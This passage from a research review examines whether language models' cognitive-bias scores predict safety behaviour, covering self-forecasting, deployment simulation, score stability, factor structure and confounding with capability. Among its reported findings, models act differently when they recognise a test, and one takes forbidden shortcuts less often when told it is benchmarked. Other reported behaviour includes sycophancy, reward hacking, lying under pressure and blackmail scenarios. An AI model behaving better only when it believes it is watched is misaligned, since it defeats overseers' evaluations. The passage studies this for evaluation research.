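For sycophancy, the link disappeared once the questions and the task were in separate conversations, apparently because the questions themselves had changed the behavior. The last column shows that a model's sycophancy after answering the questions was unrelated to its sycophancy without them. A bias test could also change the behavior researchers want to predict if they give it in the same conversation. Big Five scores predicted nothing in either arrangement.

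The link for implicit bias remained, but it was inverse, with stronger intentions to be unbiased going with more stereotyped responses. The scoring may partly explain this. Each task had two questionnaire versions describing opposite policies, and the researchers scored behavior by how well it fitted the policy in question. If a model always sorts words in the same stereotyped way, its behavior fits the unbiased policy badly and the opposite policy well. If it also endorses the unbiased policy more strongly, as most assistants would, the correlation is negative even though the behavior never varied. The same scoring could produce a match close to 1 in the last column. The result still suggests that stereotyped sorting is a fixed habit that the questions hardly affect.

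The averages also hide large differences between models. With separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link across the tasks, at about 0.65 each. The link for Qwen 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models characters to play made their answers about themselves more consistent but did not restore the link for any model that had lost it.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, added a control that earlier studies lacked, to test whether a model's forecast of its own behavior is about that model or about AI assistants in general. They used nine behavioral evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). None tested for anchoring, framing or sunk-cost effects. The 12 models included three large ones tested both with and without extended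 reasoning.

Each evaluation covers a range of situations. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each situation is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it. A forecast scores well if it identifies the subjects where this rate is highest. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0 percent for every subject, so its forecast could not identify them.

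| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
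| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
| The model's behavior in newly written scenarios | 0.14 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Asking about AI agents in general predicted behavior at least as well as asking about the model itself, and the other models' measured behavior predicted it best. However, given the same description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behavior to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

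Bias scores need the same control. If anchoring scores seem to predict when a model will give way to users, the average behavior of other models might predict it just as well, which would make the anchoring test unnecessary. This control works only for predictions about situations, because it gives nearly the same forecast for every model and so can't help someone choose between them.

Blandfort and Pawar also estimated the share of a model's behavior that is specific to that model, which is the share a model-specific score could help explain. It equals 1 − (*r*/*c*)², where *r* is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. If *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.8, the share is 0.44. The estimated share was about 0.04 for ordinary capability questions, 0.10 for reward hacking, and 0.97 for tests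 of whether agents follow a policy. If bias scores can improve on predictions made from other models' behavior, they are most likely to do so for agents.

### Similar-looking scenarios

Bias tasks measure behavior, but that does not ensure that they predict better than questionnaires and self-descriptions, which have a poor record. To forecast behavior in each evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write new scenarios from a description of the evaluation, and then measured how the tested models behaved in them. The average correlation between behavior in the new scenarios and in the original evaluation was only 0.14, and showing the test items to the scenario writer did not raise it.

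If scenarios about the same kind of misconduct predict so poorly, an anchoring question about a marketing budget is unlikely to predict much about lying under pressure. The one exception was a set of scenarios in which an agent might turn against its own organization, for example by blackmailing someone. The correlation there was 0.56. These correlations also don't measure a model's overall level of misconduct. A model could give way to users more than other models do in both sets of scenarios even if the order of the situations differed, and the correlation would not show this. A bias score might still help to rank models, but direct comparisons would have to show that it does.

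### The case for measuring in the setting of use

People who favor tests close to the task do not need to settle whether models have general tendencies. A company that uses a model to compare job applications can swap the order of two applications and see whether the model's choice changes. As with the order effects in *CogBias*, the test is almost the same as the job. The company would learn less from testing whether a wheel of fortune changes the model's estimates of UN membership.

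Developers' own safety tests also suggest that a model's resistance varies by topic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the company's tests before release and compares the model with the earlier Claude Opus 5. In conversations of several turns, the newer model did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. It did as well or better on every reported test of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or document to redirect an agent. A person who assumed that resistance is a single quality would have predicted some of these changes wrongly.

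The card covers areas including dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political even-handedness and the behavior of agents. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a later Anthropic card whose sections include biological threats, cyber, influence campaigns and prompt injection. Each of these categories names a harm or a setting where harm could occur. A framing or anchoring item could be included in one of them, but none of the categories is itself an error of judgment of the kind Tversky and Kahneman studied.

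Even a test on the right topic can leave out how serious a failure is and how often the situation arises. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that passed or failed, which measures neither. If two models each fail 5 percent of the prompts in a test, but one receives such prompts ten times as often in use, that model will fail ten times as often per thousand conversations. A bias score likewise does not measure how often users give the model misleading numbers.

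Recent models can also recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (LessWrong user cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, a judge linked a substantive choice by the model to internal signs that it was treating the situation as a test. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32 percent. These percentages don't measure how much the choices changed or in which direction.

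*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by another forum user, peralice (2026), reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the work tentative. Still, an item with a wheel of fortune and eleven numbered options looks much more like a test than most user requests do, so a low bias score could partly reflect a model behaving well because it recognizes a test.

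### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI has gone furthest toward testing models on the kinds of conversations they have in use. Its method, called deployment simulation, starts with recent conversations between users and an older model. According to OpenAI, researchers remove the older model's reply, have the new model write a replacement, and count how often the new replies contain each kind of unwanted behavior. These counts serve as a forecast, which the researchers compare with the same counts from real conversations after release. This comparison tests the method's predictive validity, and the bias benchmarks described earlier have no equivalent test.

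*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers made their predictions for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcome. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 92 percent of cases. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, reports a figure of 54 percent for standard benchmarks, barely better than chance.

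*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also examines categories in which the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 categories, and more accurate than the results of deliberately challenging prompts in all 4 that allowed a comparison. A method no better than using the previous model's rate would still be more accurate in at least 8 of 11 categories about 11 percent of the time, even if the categories were independent. Choosing categories with large changes also puts the previous model's rate at a disadvantage, because it is a good forecast only when little changes. The comparison with challenging prompts is fairer, but it covers only four categories.

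Testing models on real conversations avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. Each kind of request appears about as often as it does in use, so the forecast accounts for frequency. In these tests, unlike in traditional evaluations, the models showed signs of recognizing a test about as often as they did in real use. Developers can also repeat these tests for each new model, which matters because findings about one model may not hold for the next.

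The method is weaker for rare events and for new forms of manipulation. The four releases averaged about 325,000 conversations each, so an event that occurs once in a million conversations would probably not appear in a given release's sample. Past conversations cannot contain tricks that users invent after release. The user also never sees the new reply, so the simulation cannot show whether the model would give in on the third or fourth attempt. The main ChatGPT data exclude business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, where a sunk-cost effect over many steps would be most likely to matter.

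Outside researchers mostly can't do this work. OpenAI acknowledges that because conversations are private, the most informative evidence is often available only to the companies that build the models. Anyone can run a bias test, which is an advantage if its scores predict behavior. A general score would also be useful for settings that don't exist yet, because no developer can sample conversations from a job that no model has done.

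A developer could also build bias tests from real conversations by finding ones in which a user mentions a price or an earlier investment, changing only that detail, and having the model answer both versions. This would keep the controlled comparison that makes bias scores informative, while measuring how much the detail changes the model's answers to requests people actually make. However, a real detail, such as the asking price of a house, is often partly evidence, so someone would have to do the difficult work of deciding how much it should change the answer.

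## Whether a bias score measures a stable trait distinct from capability

A bias score can help someone choose between models only if the models keep roughly the same ranking when a tester rewords the questions or repeats them a few months later. It must also provide information that developers' existing capability tests don't. Few studies have checked either requirement directly, and most of what they found is discouraging.

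### How the prompt and the test change the score

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, collected about 2.8 million answers from 45 models. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios on eight biases, including anchoring and framing but not sunk costs. A program made 25 versions of each scenario with different specifics and presented each version at five levels of detail. Level 1 contains little more than the question. Higher levels restate the task, break it into steps, describe a good answer and finally add true background information.

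Unlike the bias scores described earlier, this one uses no control prompt. A model's resistance is the share of its replies that do not match the item's biased answer, so an irrelevant reply counts as resistance. Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8 percent for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to 57.3 percent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters.

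The table shows how the 45 models' average resistance changed with the level of detail. Availability bias means judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Overattribution means blaming a person's character for behavior that circumstances might explain.

| Bias | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.611 | 0.649 | 0.625 | 0.621 | 0.643 |
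| Framing | 0.473 | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.538 | 0.549 |
| Availability | 0.722 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.871 | 0.866 |
| Overattribution | 0.667 | 0.585 | 0.523 | 0.547 | 0.539 |
| All eight biases | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 0.655 | 0.655 |

Extra detail in the prompt reduced availability bias substantially but made overattribution worse. A figure for how much overattribution models show therefore means little without the prompt. However, these results are averages over all the models, so they don't show whether the models' ranking changed. If extra detail changed every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and a buyer could still use it.

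Larger models generally showed less bias, and 56 percent of the improvement came between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. Knipper and colleagues also say that models above 32 billion parameters can reduce bias by up to 39.5 percent. That figure equals the gap in percentage points between o4-mini and the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Because OpenAI has not published o4-mini's size, the figure is a poor estimate of the effect of size alone.

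A harder test of a ranking is whether another benchmark reproduces it. At least eight models appear in both Knipper's experiment and Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. If both teams measured the same tendencies, Malberg's bias scores should have a strong negative correlation with Knipper's resistance scores. The published scores correlate at about 0.16 for anchoring and 0.24 for framing. Qwen2.5 72B had one of the highest anchoring scores in Malberg's benchmark (0.63), but it resisted anchoring better than the other seven models in Knipper's. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate. Excluding the smallest Llama, which often failed to choose an option in Malberg's tests, changes the correlations to about 0.23 for anchoring and −0.08 for framing, which still show no sign of agreement.

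The items themselves may explain this. One of Knipper and colleagues' example questions mentions that 130,000 people traveled on Florida's interstates last year, then asks how many people live in the state. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased, so a model that knows the population is over 20 million has little reason to rely on the anchor. A framing example offers one surgeon with an 11 percent mortality rate and another with an 83 percent success rate. Choosing the second counts as biased, and a model can avoid the mistake by subtracting 11 from 100. Malberg and colleagues' anchoring question, about what share of a budget to allocate, has no correct answer to know or work out, so two tests labeled "anchoring" can depend on quite different abilities.

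### When one sentence changes the result

Companies usually give a model a system prompt, a text that sets its role before any user writes to it. A preprint from August 2026 shows how much a single sentence in that prompt can matter. It reports five classic psychology experiments, four of which tested only gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Half of the prompts named the experiment, and the other half presented the same task as routine work. Each task used either the textbook content or an invented equivalent. Some prompts also gave the model a personality, such as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others."

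The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B in four of the experiments. In the conformity experiment, the model judges the length of lines after several others have given the same wrong answer. For anchoring, 0 means the anchor had no effect and 1 means the model essentially returned the anchor as its estimate. For framing, the figure is the difference in how often the model chose the certain option.

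| Experiment | Prompt does not name it | Prompt names it | Effect of the skeptical personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 83% on textbook content, 39% on invented content | Removes it |
| Anchoring | 0 on known facts, about 1 on invented quantities | About the same | Weakens it slightly |
| Framing | About 0 | 0.62 on textbook content, 0.79 on invented content | Reverses it, to −0.32 and −0.46, when the prompt names the experiment |
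| Sunk cost | About 0 | About 0 | None |

In the fifth experiment, the model was asked to divide points between members of two groups. Without a personality, it refused up to 24 percent of these requests, depending on the condition. In the condition with the most refusals, giving it either an agreeable or a skeptical personality reduced the rate to about 2 percent. The favoritism score could include only the requests the model accepted, so the personality changed which answers were scored as well as the answers themselves.

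The preprint argues against giving a model a single bias score. If a personality made the model more or less suggestible in general, all the effects should have grown or shrunk together, but they did not. It instead proposes a "replication profile" for each effect, which records its direction, its size compared with the effect in people, and how it changes when the prompt names the experiment or uses new content. A profile would show when a bias runs opposite to the human one, which an average can hide.

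Some of the evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. "Comfortable disagreeing with others" is close to an instruction not to conform, so the model may just have obeyed it. That explanation does not work for framing, because the sentence contains no instruction to prefer a gamble when the options are described as gains. But the framing experiment used only one textbook scenario and one invented one, and four of the five sets of results come from one model. Other models might react to the same sentence in the same way, which would leave their ranking unchanged.

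Profiles would also make prediction harder. Four effects, each measured under four conditions, already give 16 numbers per model. With data on 20 models, a researcher could find some combination of those numbers that fits almost any safety outcome, but that combination would probably fail on the next model. A profile describes a model more accurately than a single score does, but a researcher has to choose in advance which part of it should predict the outcome.

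### Textbook experiments and recognized tests

The invented content in these experiments helps show whether a model is repeating something it has read. When given an agreeable personality and a prompt that named the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2 percent of trials on the textbook task but only 3.8 percent on the invented one, which replaced the lines with strings of symbols. One would expect this gap if the model had learned the famous result rather than a habit of following the majority. The comparison is imperfect because the symbol task was harder for the Llama models, which got up to 10 percent of its items wrong even without a misleading majority.

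Memory of the exact text cannot explain the framing results, because the effect was larger on invented content. The model may still have learned the general rule that subjects in a framing experiment prefer the certain option when it is described as a gain. New wording does not stop a model from applying that rule, so a benchmark that generates thousands of new scenarios from a template, as Malberg and colleagues' does, could still measure what the model has read about psychology.

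In the anchoring tests, the model ignored the anchor when it knew the fact and adopted it almost completely when the quantity was invented, which may be reasonable when the prompt contains no other information. A model's anchoring score on general-knowledge questions would therefore depend on how many of the answers it knows, and a better-informed model would appear less biased even if it handled irrelevant numbers the same way.

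Prompts in real benchmarks do not usually name the experiment, but a model may recognize it anyway. The August preprint did not test whether a model can do this from the structure of the task alone. It does show that recognition could matter, since telling gpt-oss-120B the name of the experiment made it conform and produced a framing effect. In the small experiment by peralice described earlier, by contrast, Claude Fable 5.2 took fewer forbidden shortcuts when told it was in a benchmark. Recognizing a test may therefore make a model look more biased or better behaved, depending on what it has learned to do in such a test, so testers cannot correct for this by adding a fixed amount to every score.

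### The same model a year later

Even a carefully measured score can go out of date, because a company can change a model without changing its name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, studied this over 13 months with 248,400 requests to models from five providers. Facchini gave each model startup pitches whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and asked whether to invest and how much. GPT-4.1 was the only model still available under the same identifier a year after the first round, and it received the same prompts in September 2025 and September 2026.

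Facchini measured nine effects of the founder's characteristics, which together differed between the two dates (p = 0.005). The extra money for graduates of elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage of 0.30 for founders with French names disappeared. When the model answered the same prompts again five weeks later, the extra money for elite graduates was 0.38, so the change over the year was probably more than ordinary variation between runs.

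The evidence for any particular change is weaker. None of the nine was statistically significant in the stricter analysis, which treats the 36 founder names as the units and corrects for testing nine effects. The 2025 records also lack the label that the provider's server returns with each answer, so it is unclear whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or replaced the model itself.

New versions also changed the ranking of providers. In 2025, OpenAI's model had the largest elite premium of the four tested and Mistral's had the smallest. A year later, DeepSeek's current model had the largest, at 0.77, and OpenAI's had the smallest, at 0.34. The 2025 ranking would therefore have been little help to a company choosing the least biased provider in 2026. The direction of the bias was more stable than its size, as all 16 runs in this comparison favored elite graduates.

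This is indirect evidence about cognitive biases, because a preference for elite graduates differs from an error like anchoring and may not be an error at all. Facchini also cites a study in which GPT-3.5's responses on 18 managerial decision biases were largely consistent between an early and a late version, so cognitive biases may last longer than the effects in the startup experiment.

Model rankings on benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety are similarly unstable. *The Moving Target* (2026) followed four lines of open chat models across successive releases. The order of two lines flipped in 55 percent of comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected from random reordering. This is a rough estimate because it covers only four lines, but it gives no reason to assume that a new release will keep its predecessor's rank.

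Some models answer very consistently over a few weeks. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude models gave the same answer to 97.5 to 98.8 percent of identical prompts after two to four weeks, but the figure for a GPT model was 85.6 percent after a few days. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, found significant inconsistency in the answers of seven older models to tasks from cognitive psychology. A bias score requires more consistency than an accuracy score because it is a difference between two sets of answers. If a frame changes only 5 percent of a model's choices, random changes in 2 percent of them are large by comparison.

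### What noise and small samples do to a prediction

Suppose the true correlation between bias resistance and some safety outcome is 0.5. If the bias test has a reliability of 0.6 and the safety measure has a reliability of 0.8, the formula given earlier yields an expected observed correlation of

0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.35

The share of variation that the score appears to explain falls from 25 percent to 12 percent. Longer tests can reduce the part of this loss that comes from random variation in answers, but they can't help if the score changes because the company updated the model.

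Correlations measured across a small number of models are also imprecise. To find a 95 percent interval for a correlation *r* across *n* models, statisticians usually convert it to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and convert both ends back to correlations. For a correlation of 0.4 across 20 models, *z* is 0.42 and the margin is 0.48, which gives an interval from about −0.05 to 0.72. That range is compatible with no relationship or a strong one. With 45 models, the number Knipper and colleagues tested, the interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.62.

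The two problems compound each other. A study of 20 models would detect the weakened correlation of 0.35 only about one time in three, and detecting it four times in five would take about 63 models. Failing to find a link in a typical benchmark is therefore poor evidence that no link exists.

Small samples can also produce spurious correlations. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared tests of agent safety. At first, models that were better at recognizing harmless records of agents' actions seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, but it became +0.02 once the researchers had results for 18. In a quarter of random sets of seven drawn from these 18 models, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction. A comparison of anchoring scores with a safety test on seven models could easily show a strong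 correlation that comes from the choice of models.

### Whether biases form one trait

Knipper and colleagues' laboratory, Bridge-AI Lab, also publishes *Ranking LLMs on Cognitive Biases*, which gives each model one score for its resistance to all eight biases. Such a score is most useful if models that resist one bias tend to resist the others. If a model resists anchoring but is very sensitive to framing, its average describes neither tendency.

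Psychologists have debated the same question about people for years. *Individual differences in decision-making* describes two lines of research that reached opposite answers. Work with the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery supports a general factor, a single underlying dimension on which people differ, while studies of separate heuristics-and-biases tasks have challenged the idea. In *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, Teovanovic, Knezevic and Stankov gave 243 undergraduates new tests of seven biases, including anchoring and sunk cost, and presented the results as evidence against a one-factor theory of rationality.

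Psychologists also disagree about whether rational thinking is distinct from intelligence in people. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* argues from research on heuristics and biases that intelligence tests leave out whole areas of thinking. The psychologist Timothy Bates reached the opposite view in a study of twins. According to PsyPost's *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, adding a separate factor for rational thinking did not better explain people's performance, because general mental ability already accounted for it. Bates used problems like the one about the bat and the ball, which have a correct answer that a person can work out. The choice of test matters because ability has less room to help on anchoring and framing tests with no correct answer.

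*Cognitive Alignment Deciphered* (Zhou, 2026) tested a much wider range of biases, with 72 questions covering 58 of them. The answers of 330 people fitted a structure of five factors, one each for biases of calculation, belief, information, social judgment and memory. The questionnaire's internal consistency, a measure of how far answers to its questions rise and fall together, was 0.714. With 72 questions, that score requires an average correlation of only about 0.03 between any two. Zhou also gave the questionnaire to three language models, far too few for a factor analysis.

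*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis on 156 models and found that one general factor explained 75 percent of the variation in ten capability benchmarks. No comparable analysis of cognitive-bias scores seems to exist, but Knipper and colleagues published every model's score on every bias, which is enough for a simple check.

Across all 45 models, the eight bias scores have an internal consistency of about 0.87, so they have a good deal in common, but the correlations between pairs of scores vary widely. Resistance to framing correlates at 0.88 with resistance to prospect-theory bias (giving losses more weight than equal gains) and at 0.58 with resistance to anchoring. Overattribution and representativeness (judging by how well something fits a stereotype) correlate at only 0.07.

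Much of the common part seems to reflect the difference between small and large models. Among the nine open models with at least 32 billion parameters, internal consistency falls to about 0.39. Some of that fall is expected, because models of similar quality differ less and nine is a very small sample. But people choosing a model for serious work usually compare large ones, and among those the single score is much less coherent than the figure for all 45 models suggests.

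Malberg and colleagues' results depend on weak models in a similar way. Anchoring and framing scores correlate at about 0.5 across 19 of the 20 models, but the correlation is about zero without the one-billion-parameter Llama and the smaller WizardLM, which have the lowest scores on both tests. In *CogBias*, the order of models also depends on the type of bias, although that study covers only three.

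Even the common part may not be a tendency toward bias. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models personality questionnaires with some questions worded in reverse. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool." Across five traits, average answers to the two kinds of question correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in people but at +0.61 to +0.81 in models, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with its opposite. The researchers attributed 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models to such response habits, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people. Five of the models answered every question with the same number.

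Comparing a treatment prompt with a control prompt partly protects a bias score from this problem. A model that always prefers higher numbers does so under both prompts, so the preference cancels out. However, a model that always picks the same option scores exactly zero, which looks like perfect rationality. Knipper and colleagues' score has no control prompt, so a habit of choosing a certain option can raise or lower it on many items at once. Eight biases could then appear to form one trait because the eight tests share a format. Meyer and colleagues recommend balancing the tests so that the habit and the trait favor opposite answers on half of the items. In a bias test, this would mean placing the biased answer in each position equally often.

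Safety may not be one trait either. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that three factors described them better than one. How strictly a model refused requests was almost unrelated to how truthful it was (a correlation of 0.01). By contrast, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) measured 37 behaviors, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, and found that they form a general factor. The choice of behaviors probably accounts for some of the disagreement. If refusal and truthfulness are as weakly correlated as they were in the 134 models, a bias score that predicts one well cannot predict much of the other.

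### Whether the scores are capability in disguise

If more capable models are both less biased and safer, bias scores will predict safety even when neither affects the other. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this problem for safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score, weighting the tests so that the combined score differed as much as possible between models. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the test results. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, then ranked the models by capability and by each benchmark and correlated the capability ranking with each safety ranking.

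| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognizing everyday moral considerations) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval (equal treatment of groups in decisions) | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI (ethical behavior in text adventure games) | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy (not repeating the user's preferred answer) | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues regard a correlation with capability below 0.4 as low. By that standard, TruthfulQA mostly measured capability, and the more capable models in the sample were more sycophantic. The result for calibration depended on the formula. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. The models are several generations old, so the figures may no longer hold,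 but the method is still useful.

Wang and colleagues applied a similar check in 2026 to benchmarks for agents, using models released in 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with how often an agent completed customer-service tasks. After the researchers controlled for knowledge, none of three safety benchmarks correlated significantly with task success. Models with more knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The strongest correlation after the control (0.72) was between a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks and a test of whether models answer harmful requests under jailbreaks. Those tests measure nearly the same behavior, which fits the argument for using tests that closely resemble the task.

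Whether bias scores mostly measure capability depends on the benchmark. Knipper and colleagues found that average resistance to bias within the Qwen2.5 family rises from 0.43 for the smallest model to 0.69 for the 32-billion-parameter model, without falling at any step. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relationship between the magnitude of a model's biases and either its size or its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites studies in which newer and larger models were less biased, and another arguing that greater complexity can amplify biases.

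The difference between the two benchmarks is consistent with the kinds of questions they contain. Knowledge and arithmetic help with questions about Florida's population and the surgeons' death rates, but not with setting a budget that has no correct size. Questions with a correct answer make a model's mistakes clear, but they also measure its ability. Using questions without one reduces the dependence on ability, but makes it harder to show that the influence of the anchor or frame was unreasonable.

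A partial correlation estimates how much of a link remains once capability is held constant. If *b* is bias resistance, *s* is safety and *c* is capability, the formula is

*r*(*bs*, holding *c* constant) = (*r*<sub>bs</sub> − *r*<sub>bc</sub> × *r*<sub>sc</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>bc</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>sc</sub>²))

Suppose bias resistance and safety correlate at 0.6, bias resistance and capability at 0.7, and safety and capability at 0.8. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 between bias resistance and safety. The partial correlation, controlling for capability, is (0.6 − 0.56) / √(0.51 × 0.36) ≈ 0.09, so the bias test would add almost nothing for someone who already knew the models' capability scores. If both correlations with capability were only 0.3, the partial correlation would be 0.56, and the bias test would be nearly as useful as the 0.6 correlation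 suggests.

Differences in capability can hide a correlation between resistance to bias and resistance to sycophancy, as well as create one. In Ren and colleagues' sample, resistance to sycophancy correlated with capability at −0.67. If resistance to bias correlated with capability at 0.7, capability alone would make the two kinds of resistance correlate at about −0.47. A raw correlation near zero could then hide a substantial positive correlation among equally capable models.

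The adjustment depends on how accurately capability is measured. If the capability test in the example had a reliability of 0.8, its observed correlations would shrink from 0.7 and 0.8 to about 0.63 and 0.72. The partial correlation would then be about 0.28 instead of 0.09, and the bias test would seem to add information when it adds very little. Wang and colleagues' two tests cover knowledge but not planning or tool use, so other abilities could still affect the links they found. Their sample of about 20 models is also small enough that they could reliably detect only partial correlations of about 0.62 or more. Weaker links between safety scores and task success may therefore exist even though they did not find them.

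Controlling for capability can also hide a real effect of bias on safety. Suppose more capable models make safer decisions because irrelevant anchors influence them less. The partial correlation between anchoring and safety would be close to zero, even though resistance to anchoring made the decisions safer. This hardly matters to someone choosing between finished models, but a developer who wants to know whether reducing anchoring would make a model safer needs to change the anchoring in one model and measure what else changes.

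## Bias scores and calibration

Calibration is more closely connected to cognitive bias than the other safety outcomes are, because some biases are errors in judging probability. A model that commits the conjunction fallacy has stated two probabilities that cannot both be right. How much this error worsens the model's calibration score depends partly on the measure used.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

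Suppose a model answers 100 questions, says it is 98 percent sure each time, and gets 82 right. Its confidence is 16 percentage points too high. Most models vary their confidence, so researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

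calibration error = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*N*) × |share right in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

The Brier score is the average, over individual answers, of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. The model in the example scores 0.82 × 0.02² + 0.18 × 0.98² ≈ 0.173. If it had said 82 percent every time, its Brier score would have been 0.148 and its calibration error zero. A user would still not know which answers to check, because right and wrong answers would have the same stated probability. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on calibration error alone.

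The Brier score penalizes a model for failing to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a decomposition from 1973 that splits the score into miscalibration, the ability to tell cases apart, and the uncertainty of the events. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by getting better at telling cases apart, without becoming better calibrated. In Ren and colleagues' data, the Brier score tracked accuracy far more closely than calibration error did. Much of the evidence on bias uses the Brier score, so that evidence is mostly about accuracy.

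### Why incoherent probabilities cost accuracy

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.3 and "A and B" a probability of 0.4, which is the conjunction fallacy. Setting both to 0.35 removes the fallacy. The table shows the sum of the two squared errors before and after the change.

| What happens | With 0.3 and 0.4 | With 0.35 and 0.35 |
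|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | 0.85 | 0.845 |
| A happens without B | 0.65 | 0.545 |
| A does not happen | 0.25 | 0.245 |

The error falls in every case. More generally, for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total squared error whatever happens. The smallest improvement in the table, 0.005, is half the square of the 0.1 gap between the two probabilities. By the same formula, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.0002 for a gap of 0.02, but 0.045 for a gap of 0.3.

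The argument also covers some anchoring and framing effects. Suppose a model puts the chance of a recession at 0.4 after a low anchor and 0.6 after a high one, and neither anchor is informative. Answering 0.5 both times would lower the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50, whether or not the recession comes. Asking a model for several estimates might achieve some of this averaging, although *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports uneven results. However, most anchoring and framing tests ask for amounts or choices, such as which of two rescue programs to adopt, and the Brier score applies only to probabilities.

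A coherent model can still be badly calibrated. The model that is 98 percent sure of every answer could assign a 2 percent probability to the opposite of each answer. The two probabilities would add up to 100 percent, as coherence requires, but the model's confidence would still be 16 points too high.

The guarantee also applies only to the total error. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 40 percent chance that a candidate wins by at least one point and a 50 percent chance that the candidate wins by at least five. Moving both forecasts to 45 percent makes them coherent. If the true chances are 40 and 30 percent, this correction makes the first forecast wrong, although the two forecasts together are closer to the truth.

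### Incoherence in language models

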